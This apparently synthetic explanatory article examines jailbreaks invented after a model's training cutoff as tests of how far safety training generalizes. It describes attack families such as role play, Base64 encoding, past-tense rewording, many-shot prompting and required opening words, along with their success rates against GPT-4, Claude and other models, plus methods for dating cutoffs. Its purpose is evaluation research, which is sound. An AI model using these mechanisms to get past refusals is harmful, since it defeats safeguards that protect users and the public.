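# Jailbreaks invented after a model's training cutoff as tests of how far safety training extends

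## What a jailbreak newer than the model can show

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an AI language model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Most research on jailbreaks looks for weaknesses so that developers can fix them, but jailbreaks can also provide evidence about the effects of training. If a technique first appears after the developer collected a model's training data, the model cannot have learned to refuse it from published examples. The model's response can therefore help show whether training produced a general tendency to refuse harmful requests or only refusals of familiar ones, which ordinary safety tests do not measure well.

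Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters to predict, piece by piece, the text of a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. Most of the model's abilities come from this stage, including unusual ones such as reading text in an encoding meant for machines. The date of the latest text in the corpus is the pretraining cutoff. In post-training, developers use a much smaller and often more recent set of examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It works partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations, and partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of answers that people or other models rate highly.

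Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to an original prompt P that asks for something off limits. Their mild example of P is a request for the tools to cut down a stop sign. Jailbreaks that work the same way, such as by encoding the request or by changing its tense, form an attack family.

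No developer can put every rewording of every harmful request into the training data. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, safety training therefore depends on the model's ability to generalize from a few examples of each kind of harm. Developers also combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), so a test run through a commercial service may measure a filter as well as the model behind it.

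### The test as an argument

Stated with its steps in view, the reasoning behind a test on a newer jailbreak runs as follows:

1. The attack family first became public after the developer had finished collecting the model's training data.
2. So the training data contained no example of refusing a prompt from that family.
3. If the model refuses such prompts anyway, the refusal comes from something more general than the examples.
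4. If the model complies, the refusal that it learned did not reach that far.
5. So the response, whichever it is, is evidence of how far safety training extends.

The step from 1 to 2 is weaker than it looks. Developers employ red teams to attack a model before release, then train the model against what they find, and a red team may have found the same trick in private. Premise 1 establishes only that nobody copied the attack from its publication.

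Premise 3 is probably true, but the "something more general" may have little value. Wei and colleagues tested Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from April 2023, on jailbreaks that use role play. Every one failed, including several that worked on OpenAI's GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless control request placed inside the same role play, so it had apparently learned to refuse the role play itself, whatever the request. A model that refused anything strange would pass every test on newer jailbreaks and would be nearly useless. A refusal is therefore weak evidence until the tester has also measured over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

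Premise 4 has a different problem. Wei and colleagues give two explanations of why jailbreaks work. The first is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a wider range of text than safety training does, so the model has abilities in areas where it wasn't trained to refuse. This explanation fits premise 4 exactly. The second is competing objectives. For example, a prompt may demand that the reply open with cheerful agreement, which makes a refusal very improbable as a continuation. In that case, the learned refusal may well extend to the prompt but be overridden by a stronger pressure. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the model is safe, but it does matter for measuring how far refusal generalizes, because a wider range of refusal examples might fix a mismatch without resolving a conflict of objectives.

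### Why a date is better than a benchmark

Safety is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed, public list of harmful prompts. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520. Because the list is public, its prompts or similar ones can end up in the next model's training data. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) therefore distinguishes behavioral safety, which is refusing particular wordings of a request, from structural safety, which is avoiding harm however the request is worded. A good score on a familiar list establishes behavioral safety but is only weak evidence of structural safety.

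The size of the contamination effect is easier to see outside safety. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small model on ordinary examples and another on a similar amount of data that included three repetitions of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks. The clean copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, and the contaminated copy averaged 53.3%. The nearest comparison for safety is Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten guardrails, separate models that screen prompts for harm. The guardrail with the best overall accuracy correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but 33.8% of prompts written for the study. Another guardrail's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Contamination would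 explain the large drop, but so would the new prompts being more difficult. There were only 145 of them, and about half presented harmful requests as corporate or academic work, which may be harder to spot.

A jailbreak published after a model's training data ends tests whether the model refuses attacks it could not have seen in that data, much as a fair test of a forecaster uses events that happened after the last newspaper the forecaster read. The comparison is imperfect because the ingredients of a new jailbreak nearly always exist beforehand, unlike the result of a future election. People were using the past tense and writing in code long before anyone tried either on a chatbot.

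### Between the examples and beyond them

Suppose a child is 110 centimetres tall at five and 140 at ten. A straight line through those points gives 125 centimetres at seven and a half, which will be about right, and 260 centimetres at thirty, which is far too tall. Estimating between known cases is interpolation, and estimating beyond them is extrapolation. If safety training only interpolates, the model would handle prompts that resemble its training examples but might do anything on others.

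When predicting height from age, it is easy to see which ages lie outside the data. Prompts have no such scale, and they can be new in several ways. The request may be new but ordinary in form, as when somebody plainly asks for help with a crime that no training example mentioned. The wording may be new while the request is old. Or the mechanism may be new, so that the prompt works on the model in a way no earlier prompt did, for example by filling a very long conversation with invented examples of the assistant complying. Post-cutoff attacks, which come from families that became public only after the model's training data ended, are publicized as new mechanisms, but they are often closer to new wordings.

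Evidence is mixed on how far refusal extends across these senses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training carries over to many rewordings absent from the training data, and cite work in which it carries over from English to other languages. However, *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) shows that changing the structure or medium of a harmful request while keeping its meaning can get past the safeguards of leading models.

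The most encouraging result comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which trained a defence using only plain requests, with no jailbreaks, as its harmful examples. The defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, against 96.58% for a version also trained on two families of jailbreak, and both versions refused about 10% of the requests in a test for over-refusal. The defence's refusals seem to extend well beyond its training examples, but the underlying model may still have seen the same kinds of jailbreak in its own training. Testing with jailbreaks invented after the model's training cutoff is meant to rule out exposure at both stages.

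### Abilities and refusals

Jailbreaks newer than the model also bear on a dispute over whether an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations more readily than its good behaviour does. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues that they do. In his view, many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately, so its abilities converge on something that works everywhere, while nothing comparable pulls its goals towards those its makers intended. He compares this to evolution, which selected human ancestors for reproduction and produced a species that invented condoms. Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), disagrees. He argues that judging an outcome is generally easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that models learn human values with little extra effort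 because people discuss them constantly in the training data. He allows that a system optimizing directly against a learned judge may find cases the judge gets wrong, and a determined jailbreaker does something similar.

A jailbreak test can provide evidence only on a modest version of this dispute. Soares expects the split to appear once systems work well far outside their training, and explicitly discounts good answers from present models, so a refused jailbreak would hardly weaken his position. The modest version is what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization, in which a model has an ability from pretraining but lacks the matching refusal.

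OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares a copy of a model trained on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that choose well, another trained on documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third trained on neither. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but on realistic tasks where the model acts as an agent, they did not differ on average. All three scored about the same in science and programming. However, this was not refusal training, and the similar scores show only that the documents did not harm the model's abilities, not that abilities generalize further than good behaviour.

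A tester can put a harmful request and a harmless one in the same disguise to compare how well the model's ability to understand requests and its refusal of harmful ones carry over. If the model answers the harmless request and refuses the harmful one, both the ability and the refusal have carried over. If it answers both requests, only the ability has. If it answers neither because it cannot read the disguise, the tester learns nothing about its safety training. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read encoded requests in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

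Interpreting a refusal also requires checking that the attack works. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means trying the attack on a reference model known to have the weakness. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 against an unsafe model and 0.1 against a safe one. Its failure is then nine times as likely if the model is safe. If the attack instead succeeds with probability 0.85 against safe models, its failure is only one and a half times as likely if the model is safe, which is very weak evidence of safety. Most reports of new jailbreaks give a success rate without comparing safe and unsafe models.

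### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. It counts requests, not attempts, and that makes the number of attempts per request decisive. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

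1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty, even though the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how misleading it can be to compare attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. They examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and its rival 31%. The study had taken the best of 392 responses to each request for the first attack and a single response for the second. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The researchers also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with a reputation for caution, fifty times each at a high setting of randomness, and got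 at least one response judged harmful for 83% of them. Some of those requests were not very harmful. Still, a new attack that takes fifty attempts should be compared with fifty attempts at the unmodified request.

The formula holds for a single request but not for an average across requests. Suppose half the requests in a test succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average p is 0.05, so the formula predicts 64% after twenty attempts, but the true figure is 44% because repetition doesn't help with the second half. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's attack on GPT-4o succeeded for 57% of requests at the first attempt and 88% within twenty, where the formula would have predicted practically 100%. Computing the probability for each request and then averaging gives the correct figure. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models repeated attacks this way, giving each request its own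 level of resistance, and finds on five small open models that measurements from up to 100 attempts predict success rates at 10,000. A success rate therefore can't be interpreted without k, the number of attempts, and two tests with the same rate at the same k can still differ in how difficulty is spread across their requests.

Kaur calculates that if a jailbreak fails on all 520 independent prompts in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 0.57%. This bound applies only to prompts like those tested.

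### Where the inference can fail

Even with proper counting, the argument from a newer jailbreak can go wrong in at least five ways. The dates may be wrong, because a model's safety examples are often more recent than its pretraining cutoff. The model may have learned the same lesson from an earlier public technique or text. It may be unable to understand the prompt, so its failure to produce a harmful answer looks like caution. Researchers publish successful attacks far more readily than failed ones, which biases the public record towards the conclusion that safety training does not generalize. Finally, the judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful) may make errors that differ between systems. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge with 80% accuracy on each of two equally vulnerable systems produces attack success rates of 60%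 for one and 46% for the other.

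## How to tell whether an attack is newer than a model's training

Testing a model on new jailbreaks assumes that the developer finished collecting the model's training data before the attack family became public. Neither date is obvious. Developers keep training a model after the pretraining corpus is complete, sometimes after they start selling it, and an attack may circulate among researchers for months before anyone publishes it.

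### Four dates for one model

A model has at least four dates. The first is the pretraining cutoff, and the second is the date of the post-training data, which is usually later. The third is the release date, the day the public could first use the model. Developers often revise a model and keep selling it under the same name, so each fixed version, called a snapshot, also has a date.

Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download, shows why a model's pretraining cutoff needs to be separated from the date of its latest tuning data. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 2 7b* reproduces the wording of Meta's model card (the factsheet that a developer publishes with a model). It gives September 2022 as the pretraining cutoff and says that some of the tuning data is as recent as July 2023, the month in which Martin, Stone and colleagues (2023) released the models. Between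 those dates, at the end of November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace manual attacks on refusal training to techniques that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described in 2022. A tester who looked only at the pretraining cutoff would count those techniques as newer than Llama 2. But Meta's tuning data included over a million new human-annotated examples, and some of them may have taught the model to refuse prompts that use those techniques.

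Meta gives dates for both pretraining and post-training data, but OpenAI's model catalogue lists only one "knowledge cutoff" for each snapshot, which is a poor guide to when post-training ended. The catalogue gives September 2021 for the GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots of June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024. Yet OpenAI reported a 38% improvement in the November snapshot on tasks that require a particular output format. This improvement almost certainly came from further post-training, which left the listed cutoff unchanged. The GPT-4o snapshots of May, August and November 2024 likewise all have a cutoff of 1 October 2023, although OpenAI could have trained the November one against any attack published in the following year.

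Official dates can also be wrong. The same catalogue gives a cutoff of December 2023 for the first GPT-4 snapshot, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It gives the same cutoff for a version of GPT-4 Turbo that can read images, which OpenAI announced in November 2023 with knowledge of events up to April of that year. The announcement is the better source here, because the catalogue's cutoff is later than the announcement itself.

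That impossibility also makes a model's release date the safest bound. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) deals with the related problem of testing whether a model can predict events without including events it has already read about. The paper warns that developers do not publish cutoffs for this purpose, and that the real cutoff may fall a few months after the stated one. GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot reports a cutoff of October 2023 when asked and denies knowing about anything from November 2023 onward, but such denials do not guarantee that its training data stops there. The paper recommends the release date as a strict upper bound, provided that the developer does not change the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) afterwards. The developer cannot change the weights in a copy that someone has already downloaded.

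### Stated and effective cutoffs

Researchers can also estimate a cutoff from outside, by finding out which period's text a model predicts best. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, call the result an effective cutoff, as opposed to the cutoff that the developer reports. Their measure is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) to which the model assigns the probabilities p₁ to p_N in turn,

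perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

The researchers took 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of results and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, since that month's versions are closest to what the model learned. They applied a similar procedure to *New York Times* articles, grouping them by month of publication.

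For three models trained on the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes, the method gave the correct date. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the copy in the corpus. RedPajama, a later model, had a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia in its training data, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from around the middle of 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. This was mostly because Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages on which most developers rely, contains many old pages even in its new editions, and because the filters that remove duplicates miss copies with trivial differences, such as footnote numbering. Outdated versions therefore accumulate.

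Someone testing jailbreaks, however, needs the last date at which an example of the attack could have entered the training data, not the effective cutoff, which marks the period a model knows best. RedPajama's training data includes text from 2023, even if the model reflects it only faintly. An attack from 2021 would be newer than the effective cutoff but older than much of the data.

The news articles are more like a paper about a jailbreak, because authors seldom revise either one. For those articles, the measured cutoff matched the stated one, because the perplexity of the models tested rose in early 2020, when their web data ended.

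Later work mostly confirms that a model's stated and measured cutoffs differ, and shows that either can be later. *FinCutBench* (2026) uses questions about finance to estimate when a model's knowledge ends. Anthropic publishes two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5: February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the training data as a whole. The benchmark measured February, so it missed the last five months of training data. For OpenAI's Sol and Astra models, measured knowledge extends past the official dates of 16 February and 30 April 2026. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found a wider spread for gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model. OpenAI's declared cutoff was July 2024, the measured cutoff was September 2023, and the model's self-reported cutoff was September 2021.

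Asking the model is the worst way to tell whether an attack is newer than its training. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) scores what models know about dated facts separately from what they claim to know, and notes that DeepSeek-V3.2 has no publicly stated cutoff to check either against. Even correct answers may not point to one date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked small open models about 18 recurring facts and found that the recency of their answers did not identify a single year.

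None of these methods can detect the examples that matter most here, because developers write them specifically for safety training and they need not contain any dated fact. A few examples can also be enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist their own attack with only 394 refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations. Adding so few examples would not change what a model knows about Wikipedia or share prices.

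### How a new attack can be old to the model

Even when the model's dates are known, an attack's publication date may be misleading, partly because most attacks have a precursor, an earlier public technique or text that resembles the new one. Many-shot prompting fills a very long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that two groups had already described the same technique in 2023 with a handful of exchanges. The past-tense attack, which asks how people used to do something harmful, has a precursor in Crescendo, a technique published in April 2024 that leads up to a harmful request through several harmless questions. In one of Crescendo's published examples, the last question is in the past tense.

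Every attack resembles some earlier one, so an attack should count as new if training a model to refuse its precursor would not also have taught it to refuse the attack itself. Anil and colleagues argue that their attack meets this test, because ordinary safety training stops the short version but not the long one. If they are right, the long version would be new even to a model that had seen the short one in training.

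A tester can check whether a model refuses a new attack because it learned to refuse the precursor by trying both attacks on the same snapshot. If the model complies with the precursor but refuses the new attack, that is not the reason. If it refuses the precursor but complies with the new attack, its learned refusal does not extend to the new attack. If it refuses both, the test is inconclusive, and the tester should treat the new attack as possibly familiar to the model.

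Private disclosure is harder to see from outside. Jailbreak researchers, like researchers who find other security flaws, often warn the affected companies before publishing. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, the announcement that accompanied the paper on 2 April 2024, reports that the company had already briefed other developers and academic researchers in confidence and had put mitigations in place on its own systems. It does not date the briefings, so outsiders can tell only that those developers learned of the attack before 2 April.

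Claude 3 was released some weeks before many-shot prompting was announced, so the attack is newer than the model if judged by publication date. But the people who discovered the attack worked for Anthropic, which trained Claude 3. A refusal from Claude 3 would therefore be poor evidence that its safety training extends to unfamiliar attacks.

Hosted models, which users reach only through the developer's servers, add another difficulty because the developer can change them without changing their names. According to OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613*, snapshots let customers lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. Names without a date don't offer this. In November 2023 OpenAI planned to switch the plain name "gpt-3.5-turbo" to a new version automatically, but then dropped the plan.

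Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025) quotes OpenAI's release notes for 29 January 2025, which say the company extended the training data of GPT-4o in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024. Many-shot prompting, published in April 2024, was therefore newer than the model's training data before the update but not after it. Someone who relied on OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* page, which gives a cutoff of October 2023 for the GPT-4o in ChatGPT, would have missed the change.

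A developer can also add a defence in front of a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's most successful measures against many-shot prompting classify and modify a prompt before the model receives it, so a test of an old Claude snapshot today may encounter a defence that did not exist when Anthropic trained the snapshot. OpenAI placed an input filter in front of o1-mini and o1-preview. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, this filter blocked on average 78% of direct harmful requests and 27% of past-tense ones. A tester who counted those blocks as refusals would attribute the filter's effect to the models.

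### The many-shot and past-tense models, dated

The two papers that introduced many-shot prompting and the past-tense attack tested fifteen models between them, and the table gives dates for nine. The cutoffs for OpenAI's models come from its catalogue, except GPT-4 Turbo's, which comes from the launch announcement. When Claude 2.0 launched, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that its training data included material from 2022 and early 2023. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, put the cutoff at December 2022 and added that Claude might know of some events in early 2023.

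| Model tested | Pretraining cutoff | Release of snapshot | Attack and publication | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | December 2022 to early 2023 | July 2023 | Many-shot, April 2024 | Clean |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k | September 2021 | June 2023 | Many-shot, April 2024 | Clean |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | April 2023 | November 2023 | Many-shot, April 2024 | Clean |
| Llama 2 70B | September 2022 (tuning data to July 2023) | July 2023 | Many-shot, April 2024 | Clean |
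| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | January 2024 | Past tense, July 2024 | Clean |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | Past tense, July 2024 | Clean |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 18 July 2024 | Past tense, July 2024 | Doubtful |
| o1-mini | October 2023 | 12 September 2024 | Past tense, July 2024 | Doubtful |
| o1-preview | October 2023 | 12 September 2024 | Past tense, July 2024 | Doubtful |

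Developers released the other six models before the papers that attacked them appeared. The many-shot paper attacked Mistral 7B, and the past-tense paper attacked Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 9B, Phi-3-Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and R2D2. The release dates are enough to show that each attack is newer than the model's training, so no cutoff date is needed.

The evidence that an attack is newer than a model's training is stronger for some models than for others. Llama 2's weights were fixed by July 2023, nine months before the many-shot paper. GPT-4 Turbo is less certain, because OpenAI released it after the short version of the attack was public and at most five months before the long version was. The confidential briefings took place at some unknown point in between. GPT-4o came out about six weeks after Crescendo, so it would also be doubtful if the past-tense attack were dated from Crescendo. That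 seems too strict, since Crescendo uses the past tense only in some cases and at the end of a longer conversation.

The three doubtful rows are doubtful to very different degrees. GPT-4o mini and the past-tense paper appeared within days of each other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's bibliography gives 19 July, the day after the model's launch, as the date they consulted OpenAI's announcement, so they must have added the model to their tests almost at once. OpenAI would have needed advance warning to train against the attack, and there is no sign that it had any.

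The past-tense attack may not be newer than the o1 models' training. OpenAI's *o1 Preview* page gives an October 2023 cutoff, the same as GPT-4o's and nine months before the paper. But the snapshot dates from 12 September 2024, about two months after the paper, and OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning in a process that covered its usage policies, so there was time to include past-tense requests. The attack still worked on most requests, so either OpenAI did not train against it or the training did not succeed.

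Doubt about whether an attack is newer than a model's training matters mainly when the model refuses. The tester then can't tell whether the model's safety training generalized to a new attack or the developer had already trained the model, or added a filter, against that attack. If the model complies with an attack its developer may have known about, its safety training has failed at least as badly as if the attack had been new. In principle, though, a pretraining corpus full of transcripts of a jailbreak succeeding might make a model more willing to comply.

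### A rule for any model and attack

Both papers tested models that were current at the time, so the table includes no attack older than the training data of the model it was tested on. Testers who reuse a published attack on later models will often encounter that case. A rule that covers every case needs three dates.

1. Let R be the release date of the exact snapshot tested. If the model is hosted under a name without a date, let R be the day of the test.
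2. Let C be the latest date that the developer gives for any training data, including post-training data.
3. Let A be the earliest date on which the developer could have known of the attack. This is the publication date unless there is evidence of private disclosure, or of a precursor close enough that training against it would have covered the new attack.
4. If A is later than R, the pair is clean. If A is no later than C, the attack is not post-cutoff. If A falls after C but no later than R, the pair is doubtful.
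5. If a filter stands in front of the model, count what it blocks separately. Where that is impossible, a refusal from a clean pair becomes doubtful if the filter may be newer than the attack.

The rule is deliberately cautious. It treats everything from before the release date as possible training data, although developers must stop collecting data some time before they release a model. It also ignores effective cutoffs, because a model can know little about a period even if its training data included it.

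The rule classifies the ChatGPT jailbreaks of late 2022 as "not post-cutoff" for Llama 2, because Meta's tuning data runs to July 2023. It classifies many-shot prompting as "doubtful" at best for Claude 3, since Anthropic very probably knew of the attack before it released the model. Two models released together can receive different verdicts. OpenAI's snapshots of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both date from 7 August 2025, but the catalogue gives a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5 and 31 May 2024 for GPT-5 mini. The past-tense attack of July 2024 is therefore not post-cutoff for GPT-5 and doubtful for GPT-5 mini, and a refusal from either would be weak evidence that its safety training extends to attacks it hasn't seen.

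## Encoded requests and the models of 2023 to 2026

Encoding is a simple way to test how far a learned refusal generalizes, because only the written form of the request changes. Wei and colleagues were the first to systematically record how models respond to encoded requests. In the spring of 2023 they tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced on 14 March, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had announced on 18 April. They collected all the data for each model within six days to limit the effect of updates to these hosted models.

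### The tests of spring 2023

The researchers tested each request on the models in up to 30 forms, including the unmodified request as a control. They devised most of the forms themselves and took four from a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks. The first set contained 32 requests, taken or adapted from the red-teaming material of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies had used such examples to guide safety training, so the models should have been well prepared for them. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none.

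GPT-4 generated the second set. The researchers discarded every request that GPT-4 or Claude would answer when asked plainly, which left 317. They did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data, so they could not adapt their attacks to it.

Each model gave its most probable response, so the rates for single attacks come from one attempt per request. The researchers sorted the responses by hand into refusals, harmful answers that addressed the request, and unclear cases. In many unclear cases, the model had misread the request. When the researchers asked in a simple letter-substitution cipher where to buy unlicensed guns, one model recommended websites for unlicensed fonts.

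The table gives the share of the 32 requests for which some of the attacks obtained a harmful answer.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Role play (the prompt known as AIM) | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Role play with a required rant | 50% | 9% | 97% |
| Required opening words | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Ban on the vocabulary of refusal | 25% | 16% | 28% |
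| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 44% | 47% | 25% |
| Sensitive words split into pieces | 34% | 59% | 9% |
| Request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Request alone encoded | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Five techniques combined | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the attacker had 28 attempts per request, so that row can't be compared with the ones above it. The combination of five techniques succeeded on 93% of the 317 unseen requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, so the high rates did not depend on the choice of the first 32 requests.

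### Two causes of failure

The first cause that Wei and colleagues propose is competing objectives, where a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions and predict text against its training to refuse. For example, the prompt may require the reply to open with enthusiastic agreement. To test whether the agreement mattered, the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", and the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. A prompt that banned the usual vocabulary of refusal succeeded for 25% of requests, but for none when its rules were reversed.

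Larger models would not obviously fix this. The training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 builds on, penalizes drift from the pretrained model's predictions. Training therefore has to balance refusal against plausible continuation of the text, however much data the developer uses.

An encoded request illustrates mismatched generalization, the second cause. Base64 is a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols, used for example in email attachments. Pretraining data contains enough Base64 for large models to follow instructions written in it. Safety training probably contains no requests this unusual, so a model may understand the request without having learned to refuse it in that form.

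The refusal rates fit this explanation less neatly than the example suggests. When the researchers encoded the request but let the model answer in plain English, GPT-4 refused 88% of the time and Claude 97%. Both models could read the encoding, since they correctly answered a harmless question encoded the same way. The attack's success rate rose to 34% on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude only when the answer had to be in Base64 too. In one published transcript, GPT-4 first writes out the decoded request, which is about money laundering, and then refuses it. Wei and colleagues infer that the text a model has already decoded guides its refusal. The models therefore refused most encoded requests when they turned them back into English along the way, and refused less often when no English appeared. Because the demand for an encoded answer is itself an instruction, both causes probably contribute to the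 strongest version of the attack.

### Training against role play

Claude v1.3 illustrates the benefit of training against one attack family. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. The AIM role-play prompt, which worked for three quarters of requests on GPT-4, failed on Claude for every request in both the set of 32 and the set of 317. If the 317 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate for requests of that kind below 1% with 95% confidence.

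One role-play prompt succeeded on Claude for 3 of the 32 requests, although the paper's discussion reports a 0% success rate for every role-play attack. The prompt also demanded a rant followed by a fixed phrase, which works like a required opening. A similar role play without the rant never succeeded. Adding a second mechanism to the role play seems to have weakened the trained refusal slightly, though three successes are limited evidence.

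Claude failed the harmless question under two of the four role-play prompts and answered it correctly under the other two. For the two it answered correctly, at least, it had learned something more selective than refusing anything that looked like role play.

Outside role play, Claude was sometimes more vulnerable than GPT-4. Splitting up sensitive words worked for 59% of requests on Claude and 34% on GPT-4. But Claude also resisted some attacks that didn't use role play. Asking for the harmful material as an encyclopedia article worked for 38% of requests on GPT-4 and none on Claude. Either Anthropic had trained Claude against those attacks too, or the refusals it taught had generalized to them. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the training examples.

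Patching one family of jailbreaks at a time works for that family but leaves the developer with many combinations of techniques to defend against. Ten simple techniques can be combined in 1,023 ways, and the most effective attacks in the 2023 tests were combinations.

Some safety training extends to kinds of requests it did not include. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes safety training in 44 languages and tests in 60. Attacks in the 16 untrained languages succeeded at most 1.2 percentage points more often than in the other 44. The breadth of the training probably helped, since an untrained language is likely to resemble at least one of the 44. A code that resembles no language is further from the training examples. But attacks close to ordinary writing can also succeed. In 2024, putting a request in the past tense was enough to get past leading models.

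### Refusing and failing to understand

On the strongest combination of attacks, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to 3% of requests and GPT-4 to 94%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older and smaller model, had a low rate because it could not carry out the instructions. Its responses were unclear 97% of the time, and it also failed a harmless question disguised the same way. When the prompt was a simple role play that it could follow, it complied with up to 97% of requests. Small models also failed to follow complex attacks in later tests that covered more attacks and models.

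A harmless answer from a weak model is therefore evidence of safety only if the model can also complete harmless tasks disguised in the same way. Wei and colleagues ran that control for every attack, but with only one question, whose answer was "unicorn", and one is too few. Claude failed the question in Base64, which suggests that it couldn't read Base64, yet it gave harmful answers in Base64 to 12 of the 32 requests.

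Some researchers leave out models that fail the control. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) excludes Llama 3.1 8B from its Base64 tests because the model could not decode the text, and drops a second cipher because none of the models tested could decode it. For the two remaining models, both from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, about a fifth of responses to Base64 requests exceeded the threshold for harm.

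A better control measures refusals of harmless requests as well as the ability to answer them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes to four small open models, first in plain text and then with some letters replaced by lookalikes from another alphabet. They define the harm gap as

harm gap = refusal rate for harmful requests − refusal rate for harmless requests.

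A model that refuses everything has a harm gap of zero, as does a model that refuses nothing.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Harm gap, plain to encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% | 82 to 0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% | 81 to 61 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% | 79 to 45 points |
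| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% | 37 to 28 points |

The four models look almost equally safe when judged only on encoded harmful requests. Llama has the best score, but it refused harmless requests just as often as harmful ones. Prompts of this kind usually announce that the text is encoded, so the researchers also put the announcement in front of ordinary text. Llama then refused 83% of harmless requests, so it was reacting mainly to the announcement, much as Claude v1.3 had reacted to some role-play prompts regardless of their content. Qwen refused only 12% in that condition, so it was reacting mainly to the altered letters.

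A second encoding gave different results, so the loss depends on the encoding as well as the model. Mistral refused every request in the second encoding, harmful or harmless, because it could not read the encoding. A benchmark of only harmful prompts would have given Mistral a perfect score.

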